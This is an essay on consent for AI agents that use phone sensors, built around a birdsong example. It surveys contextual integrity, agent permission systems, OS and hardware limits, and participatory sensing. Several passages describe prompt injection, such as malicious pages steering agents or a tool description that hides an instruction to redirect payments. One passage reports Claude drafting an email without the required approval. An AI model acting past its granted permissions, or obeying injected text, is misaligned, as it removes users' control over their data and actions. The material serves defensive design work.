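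Now suppose the same clip and location go to the walker's employer instead, on the same terms. This flow breaks a norm, because employers do not normally learn where their staff spend their free time. Deleting the data afterwards would not make the employer forget. The walker's Android permission would allow both flows, because it has no setting for who receives the data.

A conservation charity that maps where species live would be a harder case, because people have no settled expectation about sharing information with it. Nissenbaum's theory presumes in favour of established norms, but a new flow of information can overcome that presumption. The evaluator compares the interests of everyone affected, then ethical and political values such as autonomy and fairness, and then the purposes of the setting. Those purposes can outweigh the subject's preference, as when doctors report an infectious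 disease to public health officials. The charity might pass this evaluation, but software would have to complete it in the short time that the bird is present.

All five parameters need a value. Nissenbaum cites two large survey studies in which she and Kirsten Martin found that people may interpret a data practice in different ways if its description omits some of these parameters. An ordinary microphone prompt names the app and the sensor but gives little information about the recipient or the terms.

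Purpose is not one of the five parameters. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add a parameter for use, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". An agent's policy would need this parameter because a bird service that receives the clip could use it to train a speech recogniser, and the recipient would still be the same.

The type of information is harder to determine for a microphone. Nissenbaum warns that raw data such as GPS coordinates seem to have no meaning, and so escape the theory's norms. Companies can also infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones, as Target did when it identified pregnant customers from their purchases. Nissenbaum suggests that the norms for pregnancy should then also apply to records of vitamin and toiletry purchases. By the same reasoning, software should treat ten seconds of woodland sound as possible speech, since nobody can be sure what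 a recording will contain before making it.

### From the theory to an agent's policy

*Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security* (2026), a Google Research report with more than sixty authors, including Nissenbaum, argues that engineers should design agents to comply with societal norms and expectations. It lists open research problems but does not offer a finished method.

One difficulty is that a request can leave out facts the software needs. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reply to a coworker on Slack with a client's insurance information. Software can extract all five parameters from that sentence, including the sender (an insurance agent) and the subject (the client), but whether the reply is appropriate also depends on facts such as what work the coworker is assigned. "What's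 that bird?" leaves out even more, including the recipient.

Developers could train the agent's own model to make this judgement. Lan, Inan and colleagues prompted models to reason about contextual integrity before disclosing anything, then used reinforcement learning to reinforce this behaviour (*Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*). But a malicious web page can mislead the same model that makes the judgement. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) describe a related weakness in OpenClaw and similar agents, which keep security guidance in text files (*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*). The model treats the guidance as advice, and text that it reads later can override it. Many researchers therefore put the policy outside the agent's model and check each tool call against it.

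Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 such systems from 2024 to 2026. They started from influential papers and existing surveys and followed citations until they had 30 candidates. They then dropped nine that concerned language models without tools, gave every user the same policy, or described no concrete system. Of the remaining works, eight were peer-reviewed papers, twelve were preprints, and one was open-source software without a paper. Michael did most of the classification, with periodic feedback from Roesner, so the categories depend heavily on one person's judgement.

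They were interested in policies that differ between users. A developer might block an agent from sending passport details to anyone except recognised airlines. That rule would frustrate a customer of a small travel agency, and would be too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number. The review divides the handling of such policies into three stages:

| Stage | What happens | Main options |
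|---|---|---|
| Specification | The user states what the agent may do | Nothing to state; ordinary language; fixed choices such as "always" or "once"; structured rules; program code |
| Derivation | The system turns this into rules it can apply | An AI model predicts the rules; an AI model compiles them from the user's words; ordinary code translates them; the system uses the user's choice unchanged |
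| Enforcement | Something checks the agent's actions | Nothing; the outside tool; an AI reviewer; ordinary code; the user, case by case |

In these terms, an Android microphone permission is a fixed choice that the phone uses unchanged and enforces with ordinary code.

Twelve of the 21 systems keep the user's effort low. Eleven base their rules on formal methods, such as labels that track where private data may go or a typed language that rejects badly formed rules. Twelve use deterministic enforcement, which in the review includes both ordinary code and the user's own case-by-case answers. Michael and Roesner's main finding is that no system fully achieves all three.

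The review's own lists cast some doubt on this, because FORGE appears in all three groups: its users write in ordinary language, its rules have a formal basis, and its enforcement counts as deterministic. The review does not explain why FORGE falls short, and instead names AC4A and PRUDENTIA as the closest. Even if FORGE qualifies, the combination is rare, and none of the 21 systems has enforcement code that anyone has proved correct.

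Two other gaps matter more for a microphone. Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and all but one rely on the agent's provider being trustworthy, although the recording may go to the provider's servers first.

### What Claude, ChatGPT and Codex did

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, using new accounts. They granted each agent access to a Gmail account or a folder if it had a setting for that. They then gave it tasks under every available setting and revoked the access to see whether it stopped. They did not test microphones and could not inspect the companies' code.

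Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the request had been marked as needing no approval. When asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from the prompt. This was reproduced at least three times and reported to Anthropic on 2 July. The inference was reasonable, since the prompt was a request for an email. But under that setting Claude was supposed to ask first, and the only way to stop it from using the tool without approval was to block the tool.

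Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asked before it used a folder, but the app had no apparent way to withdraw access afterwards. A new session started without the permission, while an old session kept it and could use it again if the user returned to that session.

OpenAI's products varied more. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked users to approve every action that a permission covered, and they could not approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. Codex, OpenAI's desktop agent, had an AI reviewer that could approve actions in the user's place. The reviewer was off by default and users could turn it off again at any time, but they could not enable it for only some tools. A walker with a similar agent could not let the reviewer handle location requests while deciding microphone requests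 themselves.

These products change quickly, and the results date from mid-2026. They still show a choice the permission prompt was supposed to avoid, in which the user either answers requests constantly or leaves the decision to an AI model whose reasons are hard to see.

### A policy that software predicts

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for each task. It is designed for general assistants, whose tasks are too varied for anyone to write all the rules beforehand. In the paper's example, whether an assistant should delete an email depends on what the email contains, whether the user wants to erase sensitive messages or clear out junk, and whether the account is for work. An AI model predicts the policy from the context, so the user doesn't have to specify one. The policy is in a form that a person can check, and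 ordinary code enforces it.

When the walker asks about the bird, a system like this might write a policy that allows only one recording of up to fifteen seconds, an approximate location and one upload to a bird identification service. If a web page then led the agent to try to record for five minutes, the code would still block it.

The weak point is the model's prediction of what a request needs. The model might wrongly decide that identifying a faint song takes five minutes of sound, and the code would then allow all five minutes. It might also write the policy after reading something an attacker controls, such as a calendar invitation, which could let the attacker influence the rules as well as the agent. A person could catch either mistake by reading the policy, but asking the walker to read it would bring back the permission prompt.

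Predictions from past behaviour can also fail when the software applies decisions made in one setting to another. If the walker has approved recordings on three walks, the software might infer that the walker does not mind being recorded and turn on the microphone in the kitchen during a family argument. Two of the systems in the review update their policies from the user's decisions and give the user no way to prevent or undo the update.

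According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google's platform for company agents already uses a version of Conseca to check tool calls against the user's intent and plain-language rules before the calls run. An employer can write those rules in advance, which few phone owners will do.

### A policy compiled from the user's words

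IronCurtain, an open-source assistant that Niels Provos released in 2026, follows a policy that the user writes in plain language. In Michael and Roesner's classification, an AI model compiles the policy into structured rules, and conventional code enforces them by default. Users can also add an AI reviewer, and they can change the policy later.

A walker might write: "Record birdsong when I ask, but never at home and never when people are talking." Compiling that sentence for a microphone could go wrong at almost every phrase:

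| The walker's words | A rule that code could check | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| "when I ask" | Record only within one minute of a request | The bird falls silent and starts again after two minutes |
| "birdsong" | Send clips only to a listed bird service | The clip contains something else |
| "never at home" | Do not record within 200 metres of the home address | An approximate location is too coarse to tell the house from the wood |
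| "never when people are talking" | None, unless software listens first | The compiler drops the phrase, or blocks every recording |

The last phrase is the hardest to apply, because the phone has to turn on the microphone to check whether it is allowed to use it. A small program on the phone could check the sound and discard it if it detected speech, but it would sometimes be wrong, and the walker might consider even this check a breach of the rule.

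An advantage of a compiled policy over a predicted one is that a web page the agent reads later cannot change the rules, provided the compiler finishes before the agent starts work. The walker can also try the rules on a few examples and correct them. But an unnoticed mistake applies to every walk, whereas a bad prediction in Conseca affects one task.

### Whether software can give consent

If software opens the microphone because it predicts that the walker won't mind, the agent has commandeered the sensor even if the prediction is right, because the walker never agreed to the recording. The walker may never learn that there was a decision to make. A compiled policy is less open to this objection because the walker wrote the sentence it was made from, though not the rules that the model produced.

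Defenders of prediction can reply that a prompt answered without thought is not meaningful consent either. Michael and Roesner cite research showing that people often grant too much access when prompts overwhelm them. Nissenbaum argued in 2011 that better wording would not solve the problem, because of what she called the transparency paradox. A notice that describes every data flow is too long for people to read or understand, and a short one omits details that matter, such as which business partners receive the data.

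She also argued that consent works better in medicine, even though patients rarely understand the details of an operation, because they trust the training, certification and professional codes behind the form they sign. Online, the agreement has to carry "the entire weight of expectation". An AI model that predicts consent has no such institutions behind it yet, so her argument counts against careless prediction as much as careless prompts.

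Contextual integrity offers a way around the dispute because it treats consent as only one of the terms on which information may pass. If sending the clip to a bird service fits accepted norms, the walker's agreement to each recording matters less. This works best where norms are well established. An agent that listens all afternoon and names each bird unasked has no obvious precedent, and PrivaCI's report on a 2026 symposium of the theory's researchers describes existing norms as under strain from AI and from data that crosses contexts. Nissenbaum also acknowledges that established norms may favour the powerful. In a phone assistant, the company that trains the predicting model would greatly influence what counts as normal.

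Prompts are weak protection when people approve them without thinking, but a walker who taps "allow" without reading still had the chance to refuse. It therefore seems safer to let software narrow an agent's access automatically but require a real request before widening it. ChatGPT's safety checks narrowed access when they blocked an email that imitated a prompt injection, even though Michael and Roesner had asked to send it. Claude's reviewer did the opposite and approved the draft.

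Narrowing access can also make an agent less useful. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* simulated systems in which several actors handle a user's data, and scored them on both withholding and sharing data when they should. Protection and usefulness traded off in every variant tested. The loss would matter far more to a blind person whose assistant keeps closing the camera than to a walker who misses a bird.

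When nobody has asked for a recording, the software can only guess what the walker wants. It could still use that guess to decide whether to prompt the walker about a bird.

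## Fixed technical limits apply whatever was agreed

A user may tap "allow" without reading, and software that judges context may guess wrong or be misled by a malicious web page. A fixed technical limit holds in both cases. For example, a phone can close the microphone after ten seconds regardless of what the user agreed to or how the agent explained its request. Engineers can also check such a limit far more easily than a model's judgement. However, the limit applies even when there is a good reason for an exception.

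Designers can place limits at the sensor, in the operating system, around the agent's tools, or on the data once the phone has recorded it.

### Switches, shutters and lights

A hardware switch breaks the electrical connection to a sensor, so no app, agent or attacker can use the sensor until someone moves the switch back. Android's switches for the camera and microphone are software settings. An agent that can change system settings, as the European Commission's decision will allow certified assistants to do, might turn the sensors back on unless Android excludes those switches from the settings it can change. But a hardware switch can't allow one use and block another. The walker has to turn the microphone on to identify the bird, and every app with permission can then use it until the walker remembers to turn it off.

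A camera shutter blocks the camera's view but leaves the microphone open. In *A Two-Week In-the-Wild Study of Screen Filters and Camera Sliders* (Tjeldflaat and Romare, 2026), 22 people used a camera slider and a screen filter for two weeks. Some worried about how the slider looked to others. Participants also reported covering their screens less often in public when they used the filter. If people who feel protected drop other precautions, a closed shutter could make an owner less careful about what they say near the phone.

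An indicator light shows people that a sensor is recording, which gives them the chance to stop it. The most reliable kind shares a power supply with the sensor, so the sensor cannot run while the light is off. *Somebody's Watching Me* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) reports that most laptop webcams have a light on the same circuit, but that software controls some lights and researchers had recorded from older Macs without turning the light on. On Android phones and iPhones, the operating system shows a coloured dot on the screen instead.

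Portnoff and colleagues tested whether people notice a webcam light. They gave 98 people tasks on a laptop without revealing the purpose of the study. The webcam unexpectedly recorded for ten seconds with its blue light on. Only 28% mentioned the light when asked whether anything unexpected had happened, and 45% picked it from a list of possible events. When participants were filling in a paper test beside the laptop, 5% picked it from the list. Of the 44 people who had seen the light while using the laptop, 20 did not report that the webcam had recorded them. In a follow-up experiment, large symbols on the screen raised the share who noticed to 93% at the laptop and 59% beside it.

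The dot on a phone does much worse. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators*, Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023) taught 122 Android users what the dot meant, then gave them tasks in simulated versions of popular apps. In two tasks, the app used a sensor for no visible reason, such as the microphone while the participant looked for a song. With the dot showing, 5% noticed. The researchers then showed screenshots to those who had missed it, and only 10 of 114 found the right one. A more prominent indicator did significantly better in a second experiment with 38 people.

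Attention seems to explain much of this. In *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android*, Guerra, Milanese and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 29 students while displaying the standard indicator for eight seconds. Participants looked at it for about one second on average during a quiz and not at all during a game. They looked at a pulsing disc for about two seconds during the quiz, but for only a fifth of a second during the game. The tracking was imprecise because it used the phone's own camera, but the difference between the two tasks was large.

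Some people misread the orange dot that shows the microphone is in use. In *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, one participant mistook it for a wifi symbol and another for a workplace status light. Sound may not help much either. In *Aware* (2016), malware took a photo while participants browsed the web, and 18% noticed the camera's shutter sound.

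Indicators are even less useful with an agent, because its owner may be doing something else while it works. *AuDroid* (2016), a prototype, blinked a light on the front of the phone if an app used the microphone while the screen was off. That would help if the phone were on a table, but not if it were in a pocket. Google has announced Android Halo, an indicator for agents working in the background, and Android Authority found a new settings page for listing agents in a test version of Android 17. Both could show an owner that an agent is active, but neither would stop the agent from using the microphone.

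### Buttons that only a person can press

A permission prompt interrupts what someone is doing. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed that people grant access through the action itself. An app leaves a space on its screen where the operating system draws a button, such as one that takes a photo. When the user presses it, the system takes the photo and gives the app only that picture. The app never controls the camera, so it can't use the permission later, when the camera may be pointing at something else. A similar button for the walker would hand over one ten-second clip.

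The system has to make sure the user means to press the button. In the prototype, the button works only when it is opaque, completely visible and has stayed in place for at least 200 milliseconds. This prevents an app from covering it with a misleading label or sliding it under a finger at the last moment. The system also accepts input only from physical devices, so no app can fake a press.

This last condition matters most for agents because Gemini and the Doubao assistant operate apps by simulating taps. If a microphone button accepted simulated taps, an agent could give itself permission. Google's current safeguard is weaker. According to the Android Developers Blog (2026), Gemini is "designed to alert users" before sensitive tasks such as purchases, which leaves the agent to decide when a task is sensitive.

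Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps from 2011 to find out how often such buttons would be enough. Of the 143 uses of sensors and personal data they observed, 62% directly followed a user action, including all 14 microphone uses. After allowing for scheduled uses and for apps that merely displayed data, they found that only five apps needed permanent access. Most of the 186 people they surveyed thought an app should not be able to use the camera or location before the user pressed the relevant button. But people operated all of those apps themselves, and when an agent acts on its own initiative, there is no button press to authorize its access.

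An app can also trick someone into pressing the button. The researchers give the example of a noughts-and-crosses game that uses location buttons as its circles. Once an app has the clip, the button doesn't control where it goes.

The design also allows fixed spoken commands, such as "Take a picture". The walker could say "Record this bird" without touching the phone. A question like "What's singing over there?" would be harder to handle, because a language model would have to decide whether it was a request to record.

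Android 17 introduced a button of this kind for location. *Redefining Location Privacy* (Clifford and Rulhania, 2026) explains that the developer can change the button's colours, shape and size but not its location icon, and must choose the label from a fixed list. Google Play requires the button in apps that target Android 17 and need location only for a session, according to Android Developers' *Request session-based location access with the location button*. A developer can also add a flag that stops the app from getting a precise location any other way. On Android 16 and earlier, pressing the button opens the ordinary permission prompt.

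Android 17's location button is looser than the 2012 design. Access lasts "until you close the app", according to 9to5Google's *Android 17 adds 'location button' for apps and more private 'Approximate' algorithm*, so one press can allow many readings. The button also grants a precise location, which is more than the bird-song request needs, and it does not cover the microphone or camera.

### Time limits, rate limits and locked screens

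Android's "only this time" permission expires when a session ends. Android Developers' *Foreground services in Android 11* explains that a service an app starts from the background cannot use the microphone or camera, and can use location only if the app has background location permission. Since Android 12, according to Android Developers, these limits have applied even to apps that are otherwise allowed to start services from the background.

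These rules would often stop an agent from opening the microphone an hour after the walk to check for more birds. They do not stop a recording that began while the agent was on the screen. To end such a recording, the operating system would need to close the microphone after a set time.

A time limit on each recording also needs a rate limit, since an agent held to ten seconds could otherwise make one recording after another all afternoon. If the phone allowed six recordings an hour, the agent could collect at most one minute of sound per hour. But the first recording could still catch a private conversation.

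Blocking the microphone while the screen is locked would prevent an agent from recording in a pocket or beside a bed, but it would conflict with the European Commission's decision, which requires wake words to work when the phone is on standby. A small program could resolve this by listening for the wake word and passing no sound to the assistant until it detected the word. The effectiveness of the block would then depend on how rarely the program mistook other sounds for the wake word.

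Android 17 has one limit on agents that neither an employee nor an agent can lift. Bayton reports that, by default, agents cannot operate apps inside a work profile, the separate area of a phone that holds an employer's apps. On phones that a company manages completely, agents can operate apps unless an administrator turns this off. The work profile rule protects an employer's apps but does not limit what an agent may record elsewhere on the phone.

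### Limits around the agent's tools

An operating system can usually detect only that an app is requesting the microphone. Software between the agent and its tools can detect which tool the agent is calling and what the agent is requesting. That software has to run separately from the agent, but Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined, including OpenClaw, ran their file access controls at the same privilege level as their processing of incoming text.

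Many agents reach files, websites and devices through tool servers, programs that follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool server on a computer often has the same access as the agent that starts it. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) restricts each server in two steps. The developer lists what the server may need from a fixed set of permissions that includes the microphone, camera and location. When the agent starts the server, the user approves the details, such as one folder or one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that begins with no access, and opens only what both the list and the user allow, so the user cannot grant access beyond the list.

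To identify the bird song, one server could have access to the microphone but not the internet, while another could contact only the identification service. If a malicious page contained instructions to send the clip to a stranger, the second server could not reach the stranger's address.

To make adoption easier, the researchers had AI models write the lists for 296 popular servers. They sent lists to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% did not respond. Their percentages imply that 17 developers accepted the list, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. They report that 80.9% of the lists were correct, but that figure is based on only the 21 lists that developers accepted or rejected. Two of the researchers also wrote lists by hand for 48 servers, and the automatic lists matched 96.5% of the individual entries. Most mismatches were omissions, which would stop a tool from working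 rather than give it too much access.

AgentBound stopped all nine test attacks that tried to go beyond a server's permitted access. In one, a Google Maps server secretly switched to an attacker's address, and AgentBound's container blocked the connection. AgentBound could not stop attacks that stayed within the permissions. For example, a clock tool's description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments, which the agent would then make through a different tool that had permission to pay. Starting the container took a few tenths of a second, and each operation after that was delayed by an average of 0.6 milliseconds on a Mac.

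These results provide little evidence about microphones. The prototype has detailed controls for files, network addresses and the settings that programs read from the computer, but a container either has access to a microphone or does not. Bühler and colleagues call this "all-or-nothing" access and suggest that a separate trusted program could provide finer control. MCP servers also run mostly on desktop computers, so a phone would need its own version.

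*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) checks each tool call instead of isolating the tool. It applies written rules that allow the call, deny it or require the user's approval. Because the rules can depend on the details of a call, a similar system could allow ten seconds of recording and deny three hundred. AgentWall handled 13 of 14 test calls as expected, with an average delay of 0.2 milliseconds. In the remaining case, it blocked a deletion that should have required approval. The tests included rate limits but no sensors. Only the "deny" rules are fixed limits in this section's sense, because a hurried user can approve any call that requires approval.

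### Keeping the recording on the phone

A permitted recipient can still keep the clip or use it for something else. The surest way to prevent this is not to send the clip. A program on the phone could identify the bird and give the agent only a label, such as "song thrush".

Android has part of what this requires. According to Android Authority, its AppFunctions feature lets an agent call a function in another app and receive the result without navigating the app's screens. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google designed these interactions to run on the phone. A bird app could offer a function that records birdsong and returns the species. The agent would never receive the recording, but the bird app would have it and could upload it unless Android also blocked the app's internet access.

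The label also needs a limit, because a program that could return any text could return a transcript of a conversation. A choice from a fixed list of 512 bird species carries nine bits of information, while ten seconds of phone-quality sound takes 640,000 bits. Nobody could reconstruct a conversation from nine bits, although a long series of bird names might still reveal where someone likes to walk.

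Coarser location works similarly. Until Android 17, an approximate location was a two-kilometre-wide square on a fixed grid. Clifford and Rulhania point out that in a thinly populated area, a square might contain only a few phone users. Android 17 therefore makes the area larger where fewer people live. The larger area still suits the walker in a remote wood, since the likely species rarely change over a few extra kilometres. A phone could also add random noise to the location.

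Automatic deletion prevents a recording from being used after the deadline, but not before it. If the clip never leaves the phone, the operating system can enforce deletion by holding the sound in temporary memory and erasing it as soon as the program has an answer. If identifying a rare bird requires a larger model on a server, the walker has to rely on a company's promise to delete the clip.

### A technical grant for the bird song

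The following grant combines these limits. It assumes that the phone can identify the bird itself.

| Limit | Setting | How the phone enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The walker presses "Identify a bird" | The system draws the button and ignores simulated taps |
| Sensor | Microphone only | The system keeps the camera closed |
| Length | Ten seconds from the press | The system closes the microphone |
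| Repeats | One recording per press, at most six an hour | The system counts recordings |
| Phone state | Unlocked, with the agent on the screen | The system refuses all other requests |
| Location | One approximate reading | The system supplies an area, not a point |
| Recipient | An identification program on the phone | The program has no internet access |
| Result | One name from a fixed list of species, or "no match" | The system rejects any other output |
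| Retention | Until the answer, or 30 seconds at most | The system erases the sound and the location |
| Expiry | When the agent receives the result | A new recording needs a new press |

If the agent asks for five minutes of sound as a precaution, the phone still stops recording after ten seconds. A malicious page can't start a recording because it can't press the button. The program can only use the sound to choose a bird's name, so the purpose no longer depends on how anyone describes it. The grant would still not protect a walker whom an app tricked into pressing the button, and it depends on the operating system working correctly. The clip could also include a passer-by's voice, though the voice would not leave the phone.

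Android already offers approximate locations and has rules against background recording. The microphone button, the ten-second cut-off and the check on the result would be new.

### Captions, falls and emergency calls

A ten-second limit would make live captions useless, because someone who is deaf may need the microphone for a whole meeting. But other limits can stay strict. A program on the phone can turn speech into text, discard the sound at once and have no internet access, while the user starts and stops it with a system button. Roesner and colleagues suggest that the system could also remind the user about a long session after a period without interaction. The captions would still be sensitive, so they should go to the screen and not automatically to the agent.

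Fall detection cannot depend on a button press, because someone who has fallen may be unconscious. It needs permanent access, though not necessarily to a microphone. A small program could read the phone's motion sensors all day and report only probable falls to the agent. For the few apps that need permanent access, Roesner and colleagues propose extra confirmation from the user and closer review by app stores. A later study, *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, likewise recommends authorising background use separately from use that follows a user's action.

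A rule that closes the microphone on a locked phone must not silence an emergency call. The exception should apply to the phone's own calling app, not the agent. The agent could ask that app to call an emergency number, and the app would open the microphone for the call. If the agent could open the microphone whenever it judged there was an emergency, a fake emergency on a malicious web page could trick it into doing so. A hardware switch allows no such exception, so someone who has used it to turn the microphone off would have to turn it back on before the emergency operator could hear them, a serious drawback for a person who may be injured.

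The hardest case is an assistant that describes the street to a blind person all day. The camera has to stay on for hours, and if the phone can't run a good enough model, the images have to go to a server. Little more than a single approved recipient and an off switch would still apply from the limits in the bird-song grant. Fixed limits are therefore strongest for short requests and for programs that detect one thing, and much weaker for an assistant that must notice whatever matters.

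Someone also has to choose the limits. Ten seconds of audio is enough to recognise many songs, but a rival's bird app might need thirty to recognise a quiet bird. If Google set the cap for all of Android, it would have the same conflict of interest as it does in approving the certifiers of Gemini's rivals.

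## The people being sensed govern the collection

The people whose phones collect the data, rather than Google or an app's developer, could set the limits and revise them as they learn what the data reveals. Researchers at the Center for Embedded Networked Sensing (CENS), a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed this view in the late 2000s while building participatory sensing projects. They included Katie Shilton, a social scientist, and her colleagues Jeff Burke and Deborah Estrin.

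### Consent as a continuing negotiation

*Participatory Sensing* (Goldman, Shilton and colleagues, 2009) describes privacy as a negotiation that lasts as long as the project, whereas a permission prompt treats consent as a single answer. Participants help decide what to capture when they plan the collection, how much detail to reveal when they present the results, and what to share or keep when they settle the project's goals.

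*Designing the Personal Data Stream* (Shilton, Burke and colleagues, 2009) turned this idea into principles for software designers. "Participant primacy" means participants control their raw data and can make and revoke decisions to share parts of it. "Data legibility" means they can understand what the data reveals about them and see who has looked at it. "Longitudinal engagement" means they can change their decisions as their lives change. For example, someone may want to stop recording their commute once it includes regular stops for medical treatment.

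The researchers wanted to extend the fair information practices, rules from the 1970s that require notice, consent, access and security. Those rules assume an organisation collects data about individuals. By 2009, the collector might instead be a community group, or the "five guys from Ontario" behind a carbon-tracking app called Ecorio, which offered little information about privacy. Someone who runs OpenClaw on their own computer today is in a similar position, because they both collect the data and appear in it.

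Groups can also make decisions that individuals can't make alone. Residents documenting pollution from a factory might agree not to photograph houses, or not to send data to a newspaper until they have all seen it. Goldman and colleagues use the term "collective design and investigation" for projects in which participants choose what to sense and why, and interpret the results themselves. In "public contribution" projects, an organisation sets the question and volunteers only collect the data. *Participatory design of sensing networks* (2008) argues for involving participants in every phase of design, drawing on CycleSense, a pilot system for bicycle commuters.

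If a provider uses everyone's recordings to improve its models, a walker who records a bird so an agent can identify it is also contributing to a collective project, with no say in its aims. The exchange seems purely personal because the walker asks the question and gets the answer.

### The Personal Environmental Impact Report

The Personal Environmental Impact Report (PEIR) was the laboratory's most developed example. It used people's locations to estimate how much pollution their travel caused and how much they were exposed to. The project ran from 2007 to 2009 with support from Nokia Research, according to UCLA REMAP's *Personal Environmental Impact Report*.

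Mun, Reddy and colleagues explain in *PEIR, the Personal Environmental Impact Report* (2009) that software on each phone recorded a GPS position about every thirty seconds and uploaded it automatically. Other CENS publications give the interval as a few seconds. The team chose the lowest rate at which the system could still recognise fast driving, mainly to save power and bandwidth. Many phones also sent the connected cell tower, signal strength and battery level. The researchers wanted this data for debugging and for testing future features, so even a project devoted to participants' control collected more than its current service needed.

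PEIR's servers classified the person as still, walking or driving, and divided the day into trips. For each trip, they calculated carbon dioxide emissions, fine particles emitted near places such as schools and hospitals, exposure to particles from other vehicles, and time spent near fast-food restaurants.

A private web page showed participants their trips on a map coloured by impact or exposure. They could open a trip to see how the system had reached its figures, including the share of time on a freeway and the weather. The map also made the privacy risk visible, because participants could see that the system had recorded, for example, a visit to a clinic.

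By default, other people saw only totals. A Facebook application compared a participant's figures with those of friends who had installed it, and the PEIR site ranked friends without revealing where anyone had been. The team planned to let participants share chosen routes with people they trusted and see how often each of those people had opened their trip diary.

While the phone was recording, participants had much less control. To stop PEIR from recording a trip, they had to remember to turn the application off, which Shilton and colleagues called "coarse and error-prone". They could delete a trip later, but a gap in a shared record might attract attention. Mun and colleagues therefore designed "selective hiding", which replaces a sensitive trip with a believable one from the person's history.

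In one example, a participant wanted to hide a visit to a restaurant on a Friday evening. The software replaced it with another destination from an earlier Friday and adjusted the timing so that the pollution figures stayed almost the same. Simpler methods distorted the results. For example, rounding locations to a one-kilometre grid reduced the calculated carbon emissions to zero. Selective hiding still ran offline and needed some manual work, so participants could not yet use it in the live service. It also deceives the recipient, which may be acceptable between friends but would mislead a researcher studying where people go.

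Deleting a trip permanently removed its coordinates from the database, but PEIR did not recalculate the participant's totals, so they still included the trip. The team was still exploring how to delete data from backups. It planned to delete all location data after six months unless the participant chose otherwise, but to keep the totals indefinitely.

PEIR collected more than four million GPS points from thirty people between June and November 2008. About twenty used it regularly, and many of those were designers of the system. One participant uploaded trips on more than thirty days in the first two months but looked at the website on only six. The most frequently viewed account was visited on more than forty days, but several team members were checking it daily with its owner's permission. Mun and colleagues expected the public to upload data more often than they looked at it, because uploading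 could be automatic. An agent that operates sensors by itself would probably have the same effect, which is a serious problem for consent that relies on people examining their data.

### Personal data vaults

PEIR's traces went directly from the phone to the laboratory's servers. Shilton and colleagues proposed putting a personal data vault between the two. All the data would enter this private store first, and an application would receive only what the owner's rules allowed.

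The rules could depend on the recipient, the time, the place, the activity and the type of data. An owner might send PEIR only driving routes, or only the postcode area for each position. A filter could detect an unusual late-night trip and hold it until the owner approves its release. The vault could also run PEIR's calculations itself and export only the results.

A vault could also identify the bird and release only its name, much like Apple's proposed trusted agent, but the vault's keeper wouldn't have to be a competitor of the assistant. However, a vault controls data only after the phone has collected it, so it couldn't stop an agent from turning on the microphone.

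The researchers proposed a "TraceAudit", a record of each use and transfer of data after it left the vault. Shilton's *Four Billion Little Brothers?* (2009) gives the example of a PEIR participant whose record would show that the vault had sent raw locations on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. It would also show that PEIR had passed a summary of activities and postcodes to the California Air Resources Board and received pollution estimates in return. A TraceAudit would be only as complete as the recipients' reports, so Shilton and colleagues suggested making reporting a term of each application's contract, perhaps with outside auditors to check it.

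They acknowledged that the vault could not stop a recipient from misusing data. They had no business model that avoided mining location data, and suggested universities, non-profit organisations or banks as possible hosts. They had not yet evaluated whether vaults helped people make better decisions, but planned to do so through interviews and usage records.

A vault can also encourage people to collect more data. In *Four Billion Little Brothers?*, Shilton suggests that cyclists might record their location all day in a vault but share only their commute with Biketastic, a project that maps cycling routes. Biketastic would not see the rest of the day, but the vault would hold a full record that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

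In response, the researchers proposed a legal privilege, similar to trade secret protection, that would make the data harder to obtain in a lawsuit. *Self Surveillance Privacy* (Kang and Shilton, 2013) went further and proposed a new profession, the Privacy Data Guardian, to manage data vaults under a legal duty to act for the client. A guardian might be worthwhile for years of health data, but it is simpler to delete a ten-second recording of birdsong.

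### What other projects asked of participants

*A survey on privacy in mobile participatory sensing applications* (Christin, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2011) covers more than thirty applications. Three of them show how differently projects involved their participants.

DietSense helped people who wanted to lose weight. A phone worn on a necklace automatically photographed their meals and recorded sound samples, the time and the location. Everything went into a personal repository, so participants could let the phone collect freely and choose what to share with their doctors and nutritionists once they knew what it had captured.

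CenceMe used movement, sound, pictures, location and nearby devices to infer what someone was doing, then posted it on social networks. Users chose who could see which data and could turn off the sensing, but they did not approve each post. *Privacy in Sensor-Driven Human Data Collection* (Stopczynski, Pietri et al., 2014) reports that CenceMe erased the raw data as soon as the phone had classified the activity.

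GreenGPS collected routes and fuel consumption from drivers to find routes that used less fuel. Drivers uploaded the readings themselves from a memory card, so each contribution was deliberate. But they had no finer control, and anyone who wanted privacy on a particular drive had to switch off the GPS device.

| Project | What participants decided | When they decided | What withdrawal could reach |
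|---|---|---|---|
| PEIR | Whether to record; which trips to delete | Whenever they chose | Coordinates in the database, but not totals |
| DietSense | Which photos and recordings to share | After collection, before sharing | Anything they had not yet shared |
| CenceMe | Who could see which data | Before the automatic posts | Later sensing and posts |
| GreenGPS | Whether to record and upload | For each drive and upload | Later drives and anything not yet uploaded |

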